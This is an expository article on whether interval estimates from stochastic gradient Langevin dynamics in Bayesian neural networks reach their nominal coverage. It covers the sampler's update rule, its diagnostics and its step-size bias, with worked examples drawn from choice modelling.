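# Interval estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics in neural networks, and whether they achieve their nominal coverage

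## Credible intervals, confidence intervals and coverage

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a way of training a neural network that adds random noise to each training step. Ordinary training keeps only the final parameter setting. With SGLD, a researcher saves many settings along the way and treats them as draws from a Bayesian posterior distribution. The network computes a quantity of interest once for each draw, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% interval for that quantity. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (Villarraga and Daziano, 2025) builds such intervals for ratios of marginal effects, from which a transport planner can work out how much money a traveller would pay to save an hour. Bayesian and classical statisticians mean different things by the 95%, so whether the figure is correct depends on which meaning is used.

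### A network and its posterior

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, write it as $f_\theta(x) = y$, where $x$ is the input (such as the cost and duration of a trip), $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ is the list of parameters, most of them weights on the connections between the network's units. Training searches for a $\theta$ that makes the outputs match a dataset. Because the starting values and the order of the data are random, two training runs very rarely finish at the same $\theta$.

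When a model has few parameters and plenty of data, all the good fits lie close together. Neural networks usually have many parameters relative to their data. One that Villarraga and Daziano train has two hidden layers of 512 units, with 262,144 connections between those layers alone, and the smaller of their simulated datasets has 1,000 observations. That is too little data to determine the weights, so many settings fit equally well but can disagree about other quantities. For example, two networks can predict travellers' choices with the same accuracy while one implies that people would pay for a shorter trip and the other that they would pay for a longer one.

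The Bayesian response is to keep all the candidate settings and weight them by plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameters that the modeller chooses before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data $D$ under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},$$

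where $p(D)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, illustrate the rule with a problem equivalent to tossing a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Their prior is a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at one half and counts as much as two heads and two tails. After $k$ heads in $N$ tosses, the posterior is Beta($2+k$, $2+N-k$). If 35 of 100 tosses come up heads, the posterior has a mean of 0.36, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.27 and 0.45. For a neural network, the prior on each weight is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to the ordinary penalty on large weights in deep learning software. No formula gives the posterior for a network, so a sampler is needed.

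### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of the next coin toss, but looking it up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, and no reference book could do the same for the toss.

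For the coin of unknown bias, the variance of the next toss is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, and an epistemic part, the variance of $\theta$. Under the Beta(2, 2) prior, the epistemic part is a fifth of the total. After the 100 tosses it is about 1%, yet the next toss is barely easier to predict. The split depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues observe, for example, that a die roll is random only for someone who does not track the microscopic detail.

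In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2026) write a regression outcome as $y = f(x) + \epsilon(x)$, where $f$ is the underlying function and $\epsilon$ is noise. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about $f$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of $\epsilon$, which would remain even if the true $f$ were known.

### Two meanings of 95%

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for a quantity. The coin's range from 0.27 to 0.45 is an example. An analyst can leave 2.5% of the probability in each tail or choose the shortest range that holds 95%. Either way, the interval is fixed once the data are fixed, and $\theta$ is uncertain. Given this prior, this likelihood and these tosses, the probability that $\theta$ lies between 0.27 and 0.45 is 95%.

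A confidence interval swaps the roles. The true $\theta$ is now a fixed unknown number and the data are random. A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule for turning a dataset into a range, and the rule must satisfy a demanding condition: over repeated datasets, at least 95% of the ranges contain the true value, whatever that value happens to be. The share that do is the coverage,

$$\text{Cover}(\theta) = P_{D \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta)}\big(\theta \in C(D)\big),$$

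where $C(D)$ is the range computed from dataset $D$. The advertised share, here 95%, is the nominal level.

Coverage is a property of the method used to construct intervals, not of any single interval. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) make this point in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, a guide for particle physicists, and add that coverage can change with the true value, which is unknown in a real measurement. Coverage can also be computed for methods that produce credible intervals, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee that 95% credible intervals will have 95% coverage.

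### A strong prior in the wrong place

A textbook example, which Larry Wasserman uses in *All of Statistics*, shows how far a credible interval's coverage can be from its nominal level. A researcher takes one measurement $X$ of an unknown mean $\theta$, with Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The prior for $\theta$ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Cross Validated contributor probabilityislogic gives the resulting 95% credible interval as $X/2 \pm 1.96/\sqrt{2}$, or about $X/2 \pm 1.39$. Its centre is halfway between the measurement and zero, which does no harm if $\theta$ is near zero but puts the interval in the wrong place if $\theta$ is far from zero. The coverage for any $\theta$ follows directly from this formula.

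| True mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% credible interval | 99% | 96% | 78% | 41% | 11% | 1% |

The prior gives a probability of only about 0.3% to means more than 3 away from zero. The average coverage, weighted by the prior probability of each true mean, is exactly 95%.

That is no coincidence. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, give a short proof for any model whose likelihood is correct. Imagine drawing a true value from the prior and then a dataset from the likelihood. The same pairs turn up, with the same frequencies, if one draws the dataset first and then a true value from the posterior for that dataset. Seen in that order, the credible interval contains the truth with probability 95% for every single dataset, simply because that is how its makers built it. So

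$$\int \text{Cover}(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = 0.95.$$

Credible intervals from an exact posterior with the right likelihood have nominal coverage when averaged over the prior. Nominal coverage at a fixed true parameter value is a harder requirement, and the two kinds of coverage differ under any prior that is not flat.

Statisticians disagree about how useful average coverage is. Harris and Breheny consider it a reasonable standard when a method estimates many parameters at once and shrinks them towards zero, because one can then average over the parameters actually in the problem instead of hypothetical draws from a prior. Heinrich and colleagues call it "of academic rather than practical interest", at least for a flat prior, because very large parameter values dominate the average and physicists care about small ones. They warn that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero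 coverage for some true values. But in the simplest version of their own counting experiment, with a flat prior and no background events, the 90% upper limits never cover less than 90% of the time, so a questionable prior can also make intervals too cautious.

The forum contributor defends the Bayesian interval by arguing that a prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 is equivalent to one extra measurement that came out at exactly 0, and that a classical statistician who accepted that measurement would compute the same interval. This is correct, but it leaves open whether the extra measurement is information or invention. The standard confidence interval, $X \pm 1.96$, omits the extra measurement and covers 95% of the time at every true mean, but it is about 40% wider. For the weights of a neural network, the extra measurement is closer to invention. Modellers choose a zero-centred Gaussian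 largely because it is convenient, and hardly anyone believes that the true function was drawn from it. Coverage averaged over such a prior therefore gives limited reassurance, so coverage at a fixed truth is the standard that matters for networks.

More data improve coverage, at least in small problems. Increasing the number of measurements from one to 100 reduces the prior's influence to one part in 101 and raises coverage at a true mean of 5 from 1% to 92%. This improvement is not assured for a network with far more weights than observations. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, argues that the gap between posterior probability and coverage can be much larger in high-dimensional models than in small ones. One of his examples is the usual Bayesian band for an entire cumulative distribution function, which has a worst-case coverage of zero.

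### What the interval is about

An interval from a neural network can be for a single weight, the function's value at some input, a quantity derived from the function, or a future observation. People call all four kinds of interval "calibrated", but the word means something different for each.

In the Gaussian example, $\theta$ had a true value, and one could ask whether the interval contained it. A single weight in a neural network has no such value because it is not identifiable. Different settings of the weights give exactly the same function, so no amount of data can separate them. For example, exchanging two units in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the output the same for every input. A layer of 10 units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and the number of arrangements for a layer of 512 has 1,167 digits. According to *Variational Inference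 Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024), each peak of the posterior can have that many copies. Another symmetry arises with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights entering a ReLU unit and halving those leaving it does not change the function.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, trained networks with two hidden units on simple data, saved 10,000 of them, and plotted the output weights. The plot shows the duplication, with the main peak appearing twice as mirror images. Under the exact posterior, the weights that link a given input to the hidden units all have the same distribution, so a perfect sampler would return the same 95% interval for each of them. Without a constraint that breaks the symmetry, an individual weight has no unique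 true value for that interval to cover.

Function values avoid this problem because rearranging the units does not change $f(x)$. A 95% interval for the function value at input $x$ is calibrated if, over repeated datasets, it contains the true $f(x)$ 95% of the time. This is hard to check on real data, which provide only noisy observations of $f(x)$.

A derived quantity, such as a marginal effect (the change in the output per unit change in one input), also avoids the symmetry problem and has its own true value. Good intervals for the function do not guarantee good intervals for quantities derived from it. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Economists mostly want the slopes, or ratios of them such as the marginal rate of substitution, which is the ratio of two marginal effects on utility.

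The right interval for a future observation is a prediction interval, which accounts for both noise and uncertainty about $f$. Researchers can test its calibration by counting how many held-out outcomes fall inside their intervals, which is why Haußmann and colleagues focus on prediction intervals. The count is an average over inputs, so intervals that are too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones can still pass the test.

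Prediction intervals can also cover held-out data well when the intervals for $f$ miss the truth. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the network is wrong by 0.3 at some input, and the posterior spread there is almost zero. The interval for the function value misses the truth, but the 95% prediction interval, whose width is nearly all noise, still contains 94% of new observations. Techniques that correct prediction intervals do not correct the intervals for $f$. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of the interval, guarantees coverage of future outcomes on average even when the model is wrong, but as Villarraga and Daziano note, it provides no inference about the effects of the inputs.

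Villarraga and Daziano call interval estimation and hypothesis testing with deep learning "open problems" in choice modelling. For SGLD, the question is whether its 95% intervals for function values, derived quantities and future observations contain the true value in 95% of repeated datasets, and whether researchers can base hypothesis tests on them. The intervals can fail because the draws do not follow the posterior, or because even exact draws from the posterior would give intervals with too little coverage.

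## How an interval is computed from SGLD samples

SGLD is a version of Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, that needs less computation. Langevin dynamics moves a point at random so that, over a long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's probability. Here the point is the network's parameters $\theta$ and the probabilities are those of the posterior, so parameter settings saved along the way can serve as posterior draws.

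### The update, term by term

In continuous time, as Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) write it in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, the process is

$$d\theta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta_t \mid D)\,dt + dW_t.$$

The first term moves $\theta$ along $\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D)$, the direction in which the posterior density rises fastest. $W_t$ is Brownian motion, or accumulated Gaussian noise, which keeps $\theta$ from settling at the peak. The constant $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule is infeasible to compute for a realistic network, but it drops out because its gradient is zero.

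A computer has to move in discrete steps. With a step of size $\epsilon$, the push is $\epsilon/2$ times the gradient, and the noise has variance $\epsilon$. The log posterior contains one term for each of the $N$ observations, so an exact gradient needs a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, estimated it from a random batch of $n$ observations instead, as ordinary network training does. Their update is

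$$\Delta\theta_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \log p(d_{ti} \mid \theta_t)\right) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \epsilon_t),$$

where $d_{ti}$ is the $i$-th observation in batch $t$.

The first gradient comes from the prior. If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, this term equals $-\theta/\sigma^2$ and pulls every weight towards zero. The sum over the batch gives the direction that would make the batch's outcomes more probable. The factor $N/n$ scales this sum up to the size of the full dataset, so with 1,000 observations and batches of 100 it is 10. Without it, the sampler would target the posterior for a dataset of only 100 observations, and in a regular model the intervals would be about three times too wide. The noise $\eta_t$ is drawn independently for each weight.

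Suppose a weight is 0.5, its prior variance is 1, the batch gradient sums to 3, and the step size is 0.0001. The total gradient is $-0.5 + 10 \times 3 = 29.5$, which moves the weight by about 0.0015. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$, nearly seven times as large, so a single step is mostly noise. Over 1,000 steps with an unchanged gradient, however, the gradient would move the weight by about 1.5, while the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3.

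A one-dimensional case shows why the noise variance has to equal the step size. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the gradient of the log posterior is $-\theta/s^2$, and each step shrinks $\theta$ by the factor $1 - \epsilon/(2s^2)$. For small $\epsilon$, this removes a fraction $\epsilon/s^2$ of the variance of $\theta$, while the noise adds $\epsilon$. The two balance when the variance is $s^2$, the posterior variance. If the noise had half the variance, they would balance at $s^2/2$.

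Estimating the gradient from a batch adds noise with variance $(\epsilon/2)^2 V$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradient estimate. Halving the step size halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters that of the batch noise. Welling and Teh therefore let the step size fall towards zero. They require the step sizes to sum to infinity, so that the chain can still travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum. An exact Langevin sampler tests each move against the full dataset and rejects some of them. SGLD omits this test, which is justified when the steps are small. In practice, many researchers keep the step size fixed, as Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) note in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, and this biases the draws.

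### Converting between conventions

Many papers write the same algorithm differently. Kim, Song and Liang (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts*, use a step $\gamma$ and noise of variance $2\gamma T$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \nabla \tilde U(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\gamma T}\,z_t, \qquad z_t \sim N(0, 1),$$

where $\tilde U$ is the batch estimate of the negative log posterior and $T$ is the posterior temperature, which is 1 under Bayes' rule. Setting $\gamma = \epsilon/2$ and $T = 1$ recovers Welling and Teh's update. A step size of 0.00001 in one paper is thus the same as 0.00002 in another.

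Mixing the two conventions makes the interval too narrow. Taking the full step $\gamma$ but adding noise of variance $\gamma$ halves the variance of the draws. The nominal 95% interval then extends 1.39 posterior standard deviations on either side of the centre instead of 1.96, and contains about 83% of the posterior probability.

The noise variance is also easy to get wrong because deep learning software usually averages the loss over the batch. A learning rate $\ell$ on that average loss corresponds to $\gamma = \ell/N$, so the noise needs variance $2\ell/N$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 observations, the variance is 0.00002. Using $2\ell$ instead would sample the posterior at a temperature of 1,000.

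### Running the chain

*Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, a page in the documentation of the Python library pbnn, shows the usual sequence in a small example. It fits a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, 2,701 parameters in all, to 100 noisy points on the curve $\sin(2x) + \cos(x)$. The code starts from small random weights and takes 100,000 steps with batches of 32. It discards the first 80,000 steps and saves the network at every hundredth step after that, which gives 200 saved networks.

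A random start is the simplest choice, but the chain can spend much of its run travelling to a region where the network fits the data. Teh and colleagues start their simulations at the peak of the posterior. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that recent samplers for neural networks start from weights that an ordinary optimiser has already found. Villarraga and Daziano first train only the simple, nearly linear part of their choice model, with the other layers frozen, then unfreeze everything and begin sampling. Their chain starts where a simple explanation fits well, and a short run may never leave that neighbourhood. The modeller may want this, but the resulting interval depends on where the chain started as well as on the posterior.

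Burn-in is the early part of the run that the researcher discards. Welling and Teh suggest saving draws once the batch noise is small relative to the injected noise. For a single parameter, the ratio of the two variances is $\epsilon V/4$. In one of their experiments, this ratio reached their threshold of 0.1 after about 10,000 of 500,000 steps. Rajpal and colleagues, working with a network that recognises handwritten digits, simply discard the first 100 of 200 passes through the data. Welling and Teh's criterion concerns only the size of the noise, so a chain can meet it while still drifting towards the bulk of the posterior.

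Thinning means saving only every $k$-th step. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so thinning loses little information and saves a lot of storage. One image classifier that Sommer and colleagues sample has 11.2 million parameters, so at four bytes each, a single draw takes about 45 megabytes and 1,000 draws take about 45 gigabytes. If the step size decreases during the run, later draws lie closer together and should count for less. Welling and Teh weight each draw by its step size, or save a draw only when the step sizes since the last saved draw add up to a fixed total.

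Researchers can also run several chains from different starts and pool the draws. Sommer and colleagues use ten chains for small regression problems and eight for one of their image tasks. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) takes only one draw from each of many chains, with a sampler that uses the full dataset.

### From draws to an interval

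For an input $x$ and the $s$-th of $S$ saved draws, $\theta_s$, the function value, the marginal effect of the $k$-th input and the ratio of two marginal effects are

$$f^{(s)} = f_{\theta_s}(x), \qquad m_k^{(s)} = \frac{\partial f_{\theta_s}(x)}{\partial x_k}, \qquad r^{(s)} = \frac{m_k^{(s)}}{m_l^{(s)}}.$$

The software that trains the network also computes the derivatives, at little extra cost. If $q^{(s)}$ stands for any of these quantities, the 95% credible interval is

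$$\left[\,Q_{0.025}\big(q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(S)}\big),\; Q_{0.975}\big(q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(S)}\big)\right],$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the draws lies. With 1,000 draws, one sorts the results and reads off roughly the 25th and the 975th. If the draws carry weights, one adds up the weights along the sorted list until they reach 2.5% and 97.5% of the total.

Consider an invented network that predicts travellers' utility from the duration and cost of a trip. Five of its 1,000 draws might look like this:

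| Draw | Effect of one more hour | Effect of one more dollar | Ratio (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | −0.050 | 25 |
| 2 | −0.98 | −0.070 | 14 |
| 3 | −1.32 | −0.060 | 22 |
| 4 | −1.08 | −0.054 | 20 |
| 5 | −1.20 | −0.075 | 16 |

Suppose that, over all the draws, the effect of an hour is Gaussian with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the effect of a dollar is independently Gaussian with mean −0.06 and standard deviation 0.01. The ratio then has a median of \$20 and a 95% interval from about \$12 to \$32. The interval is asymmetric, as intervals for ratios usually are, and using quantiles captures this without any special treatment.

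The quantity of interest should be computed within each draw before taking quantiles. Dividing the end points of the two separate intervals would give a range from \$10 to \$39, which is too wide because it pairs extremes that seldom occur in the same draw. Similarly, an interval for the average over a group of travellers should come from averaging within each draw and then taking quantiles of the $S$ averages. Averaging over the draws first leaves one number per traveller, and the spread of those numbers measures differences between travellers rather than the model's uncertainty.

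Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the effect of a dollar had a standard deviation of 0.03, about 2% of its draws would be positive. Those draws would give negative ratios, and draws near zero on either side would give ratios that are very large in magnitude. The quantiles could still be computed, but the average ratio would depend on a handful of draws.

An interval for a future observation, called a prediction interval, also requires adding simulated noise to each draw's prediction. The pbnn example adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the level that generated its data. With that noise, if the draws of the curve have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval for the curve extends 0.10 either side of the centre and the prediction interval extends 0.22. Both intervals are pointwise, so a band made of 95% intervals at many inputs has less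 than a 95% chance of containing the entire curve.

### Monte Carlo error in the end points

The quantiles of a finite sample only estimate the quantiles of the distribution behind it, and draws from one chain resemble their neighbours. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ places apart, the autocorrelation time and the effective sample size are

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k, \qquad S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S}{\tau}.$$

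If a chain's correlations decay geometrically and neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.96, $\tau$ is about 50. A sample of 1,000 stored draws is then equivalent to about 20 independent draws, so each 2.5% tail contains about half an independent draw on average.

Twenty independent draws are too few for a 95% interval, because even the range from the smallest to the largest contains on average only 19/21, or about 90%, of the posterior probability. A sampler that follows the posterior perfectly can therefore give intervals that are too narrow if the run is short.

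The error in an end point is larger than the error in the mean. The standard error of the $\alpha$-quantile is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{S_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $p(q_\alpha)$ is the posterior density at the quantile. For a Gaussian posterior this is $2.67/\sqrt{S_{\text{eff}}}$ posterior standard deviations at the 2.5% point, against $1/\sqrt{S_{\text{eff}}}$ for the mean. Equal precision takes about seven times as many effective draws.

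Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give a recipe that does not require the density. It takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of a Beta($S_{\text{eff}}\alpha + 1$, $S_{\text{eff}}(1-\alpha) + 1$) distribution and finds the draws at those positions in the sorted list. These two draws give a 90% range for the error in the end point. For a Gaussian posterior, whose lower end point belongs 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, the recipe gives:

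| Effective draws | Effective draws in each tail | 90% range for the lower end point (posterior standard deviations from the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | −2.39 to −0.95 |
| 400 | 10 | −2.16 to −1.73 |
| 1,000 | 25 | −2.09 to −1.82 |

Even if all 200 draws in the pbnn example are independent, only five fall in each tail. Villarraga and Daziano report 5,000 passes through the data but no step size, burn-in, number of saved draws or effective sample size, so a reader cannot work out how much of this error their intervals contain.

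The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. Vehtari and colleagues often find that a chain estimates tail quantiles less efficiently than the mean or median. They recommend a separate "tail" effective sample size, the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5% and 95% quantiles. For a 95% interval, an analyst can apply the same calculation to the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Raising these effective sample sizes takes a longer run, a faster-moving chain or more chains, and more thinning does not help.

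### Checking the chains

The oldest check is a trace plot, which shows the quantity of interest at each saved step. A healthy trace fluctuates around a fixed level. A slow trend suggests that burn-in was too short, and long flat stretches suggest that the chain moves too slowly. Vehtari and colleagues show that one chain is not enough, because two traces can each look stable yet settle at different levels.

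R-hat turns that comparison into a number. For $K$ chains of $L$ draws each, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B/L$ the variance of the chain means. Then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L} + \frac{B}{L\,W}}.$$

If the chains have mixed, their means barely differ and $\hat R$ is close to 1. If the standard deviation of the chain means is half the standard deviation within a chain, $\hat R$ is about 1.12. The current version splits each chain in half, so that a trend within a chain also raises the value, and replaces the draws with their ranks, so that a few extreme values cannot hide a problem. It also applies the test to distances from the median, which catches chains that share a centre but differ in width. This matters for intervals because their end points lie in the tails. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample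 size above 400. The older threshold for $\hat R$ was 1.1.

Agreement between chains is weaker evidence of convergence with SGLD than with exact samplers. SGLD chains with the same step size and batch size share the same bias, so they can agree on the wrong distribution. R-hat works best when the chains start far apart. If they all start at the same optimised solution, they may agree only because none has moved away from it.

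These checks should be applied to the quantities that the analyst reports, not to the weights. Swapping a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, so two chains can settle on the same solution with the units in a different order. R-hat for the weights would then be large even though the two chains contain the same functions. In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found this kind of failure in small networks, and found that chains whose weights had not converged could still give accurate predictions.

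Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compared mixing for predictions and weights in larger networks, using a sampler that needs much more computation than SGLD. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 98% on a set of film reviews. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. The 1.1 threshold is lenient by today's standard, and intervals for the remaining 9% of predictions on the photographs could still be unreliable. Good mixing for predictions does not guarantee good mixing for slopes, so an analyst who reports a marginal rate of substitution should compute R-hat and the tail effective sample size for that ratio.

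### Related methods

The recipe from draws to quantiles is the same for a whole family of methods, which differ in what they treat as a draw.

Preconditioned SGLD gives every weight its own step size, based on a running average of its squared gradients, and scales the injected noise to match. As in SGLD, the saved iterates are the draws. The popular version omits a computationally intensive correction term, and Rajpal and colleagues point out that this distorts the distribution of the draws. Cyclical SGLD repeatedly raises the step size and lowers it along a cosine curve. The large steps move the chain to new regions, and the researcher saves iterates in each cycle while the steps are small.

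Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the weights a velocity, so that the chain keeps moving in a consistent direction instead of wandering, and adds friction to counter the batch noise. Each draw consists of the weights at a saved step, without the velocity. Sommer and colleagues' method also uses a velocity but relies on the randomness of the batches instead of injecting noise.

Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo computes gradients from the entire dataset, simulates a long trajectory, and accepts or rejects its end point. An accepted end point becomes the next draw, and a rejection repeats the previous draw. Given enough time, the method samples the true posterior, so *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) uses it as the ground truth for judging methods that need less computation, including SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues needed 512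 specialised processors to run it, and a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the data.

Other methods draw from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent and records the mean and variance of the weights. The Laplace approximation trains the network to a peak of the posterior and sets the width of the Gaussian from the curvature there. Variational inference adjusts the Gaussian until it is as close to the posterior as possible, usually assuming that all the weights are independent. Draws from the fitted Gaussian have no autocorrelation, and extra draws take almost no computation. The interval can still be wrong when the Monte Carlo error is tiny, because the Gaussian describes at best the surroundings of one solution. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) finds that assuming independent weights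 does little harm to the approximation once a small network has two hidden layers, at least around a single peak.

Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. If dropout continues at prediction time, each random subset gives a different network, and each network counts as a draw.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, with each network treated as one equally weighted draw. The draws are independent, but each is found by optimisation, not by sampling the region around it. Training each network takes a lot of computation, so ensembles are small. Ten networks are too few to give a meaningful 2.5% quantile, so a 95% interval requires assuming a shape for the distribution. This is typically a Gaussian, for which the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

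## Theory of the sampler: how far SGLD departs from the posterior

The draws from SGLD may have a different spread from the posterior, which makes the interval wrong even if the posterior is right. Large steps and noisy gradients scatter the draws too widely, so the interval is too wide. A chain that moves too slowly visits only part of the posterior, so the interval is too narrow. Most theorems about SGLD concern draws that are too scattered, but slow chains are especially common when sampling neural networks.

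### Steps that shrink to zero

When Welling and Teh proposed SGLD, they argued informally that the batch noise becomes negligible as the steps shrink. Teh and colleagues later proved that if the step sizes fall to zero but sum to infinity, and the posterior is well behaved, then the average of a quantity over the chain, with each draw weighted by its step size, converges to its posterior average. The weighted distribution of the draws also converges to the posterior, so its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles converge to the posterior's, provided that the posterior density is positive there.

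Here "well behaved" means that the gradient of the log posterior grows at most linearly with the size of the parameters and on average points back towards the centre, and that the moments of the batch error obey a similar limit. Teh and colleagues check these conditions for a linear Gaussian model and for logistic regression. Many neural networks violate them. The simplest two-layer network, with one weight in each layer, has output $abx$. The gradient of its squared-error loss with respect to $a$ contains $ab^2x^2$, which grows as the cube of the weights.

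The theory also gives the speed of convergence. If the $k$-th step has a size proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, then after $K$ steps the chain has run for a total time of about $K^{1-\alpha}$, and the random error in an average shrinks like one over the square root of that time. The bias from taking finite steps shrinks like $K^{-\alpha}$. Steps that shrink fast keep the bias small but leave the chain little time to explore. The best compromise is $\alpha = 1/3$, for which both errors shrink like $K^{-1/3}$. (The paper's abstract attaches this rate to the squared error, but the theorem gives it for the error itself.)

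An ordinary sampler's error shrinks like $K^{-1/2}$ in the number of steps $K$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. SGLD with the best step-size schedule needs 1,000 times as many for the same reduction. Teh and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the decreasing step sizes, not to the minibatches. They also stress that the result holds in the limit of infinitely many steps and may not be informative about a finite run.

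### Constant steps in a model with an exact answer

Shrinking the step slows the chain as it runs, so most users keep the step constant. We can calculate the effect of a constant step on an interval exactly in a simple model, where $N$ observations have variance 1 and an unknown mean $\theta$, and the prior is flat. The posterior is Gaussian, centred on the sample mean $\bar y$, with variance $1/N$, and its 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage.

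Let SGLD use the step $\gamma = \eta/N$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate on the average loss, and batches of $p$ observations drawn with replacement. If $\bar y_S$ is the batch mean, one update is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \bar y = (1-\eta)(\theta_t - \bar y) + \eta(\bar y_S - \bar y) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\,z_t.$$

The first term keeps a fraction $(1-\eta)^2$ of the current variance. The batch adds about $\eta^2/p$, because a batch mean has variance $1/p$, and the injected noise adds $2\eta/N$. The variance $v$ settles where these balance:

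$$v = (1-\eta)^2 v + \frac{\eta^2}{p} + \frac{2\eta}{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{2 + \eta N/p}{N(2-\eta)}.$$

The exact posterior variance is $1/N$. The 2 in the numerator comes from the injected noise, and the term $\eta N/p$ comes from the batches. Successive draws have correlation $1-\eta$, so the autocorrelation time, which is the number of steps needed for one independent draw, is $(2-\eta)/\eta$.

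With 10,000 observations and batches of 100, a pass through the data takes 100 steps, and a long chain gives these results:

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Width relative to the correct interval | Coverage of the 95% interval | Steps per independent draw | Passes per independent draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.51 | over 99.99% | 19 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 98.4% | 199 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 95.5% | 1,999 | 20 |
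| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 95.1% | 19,999 | 200 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the interval is 2.5 times too wide and almost always contains the true mean. At a rate of 0.001, the interval is nearly right, but reaching the effective sample size of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend takes about 800,000 steps, or 8,000 passes through the data.

The ratio of batch noise to injected noise is $\eta N/(2p)$ here, which is 5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.001. Welling and Teh start saving draws when this ratio is below 0.1, so their criterion separates these cases.

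Changing the batch size does not escape the trade-off. If SGLD's variance exceeds the posterior variance by a fraction $\delta$, and an independent draw costs $c$ passes through the data, the formulas above give

$$\delta \times c = 1 + \frac{p}{N}.$$

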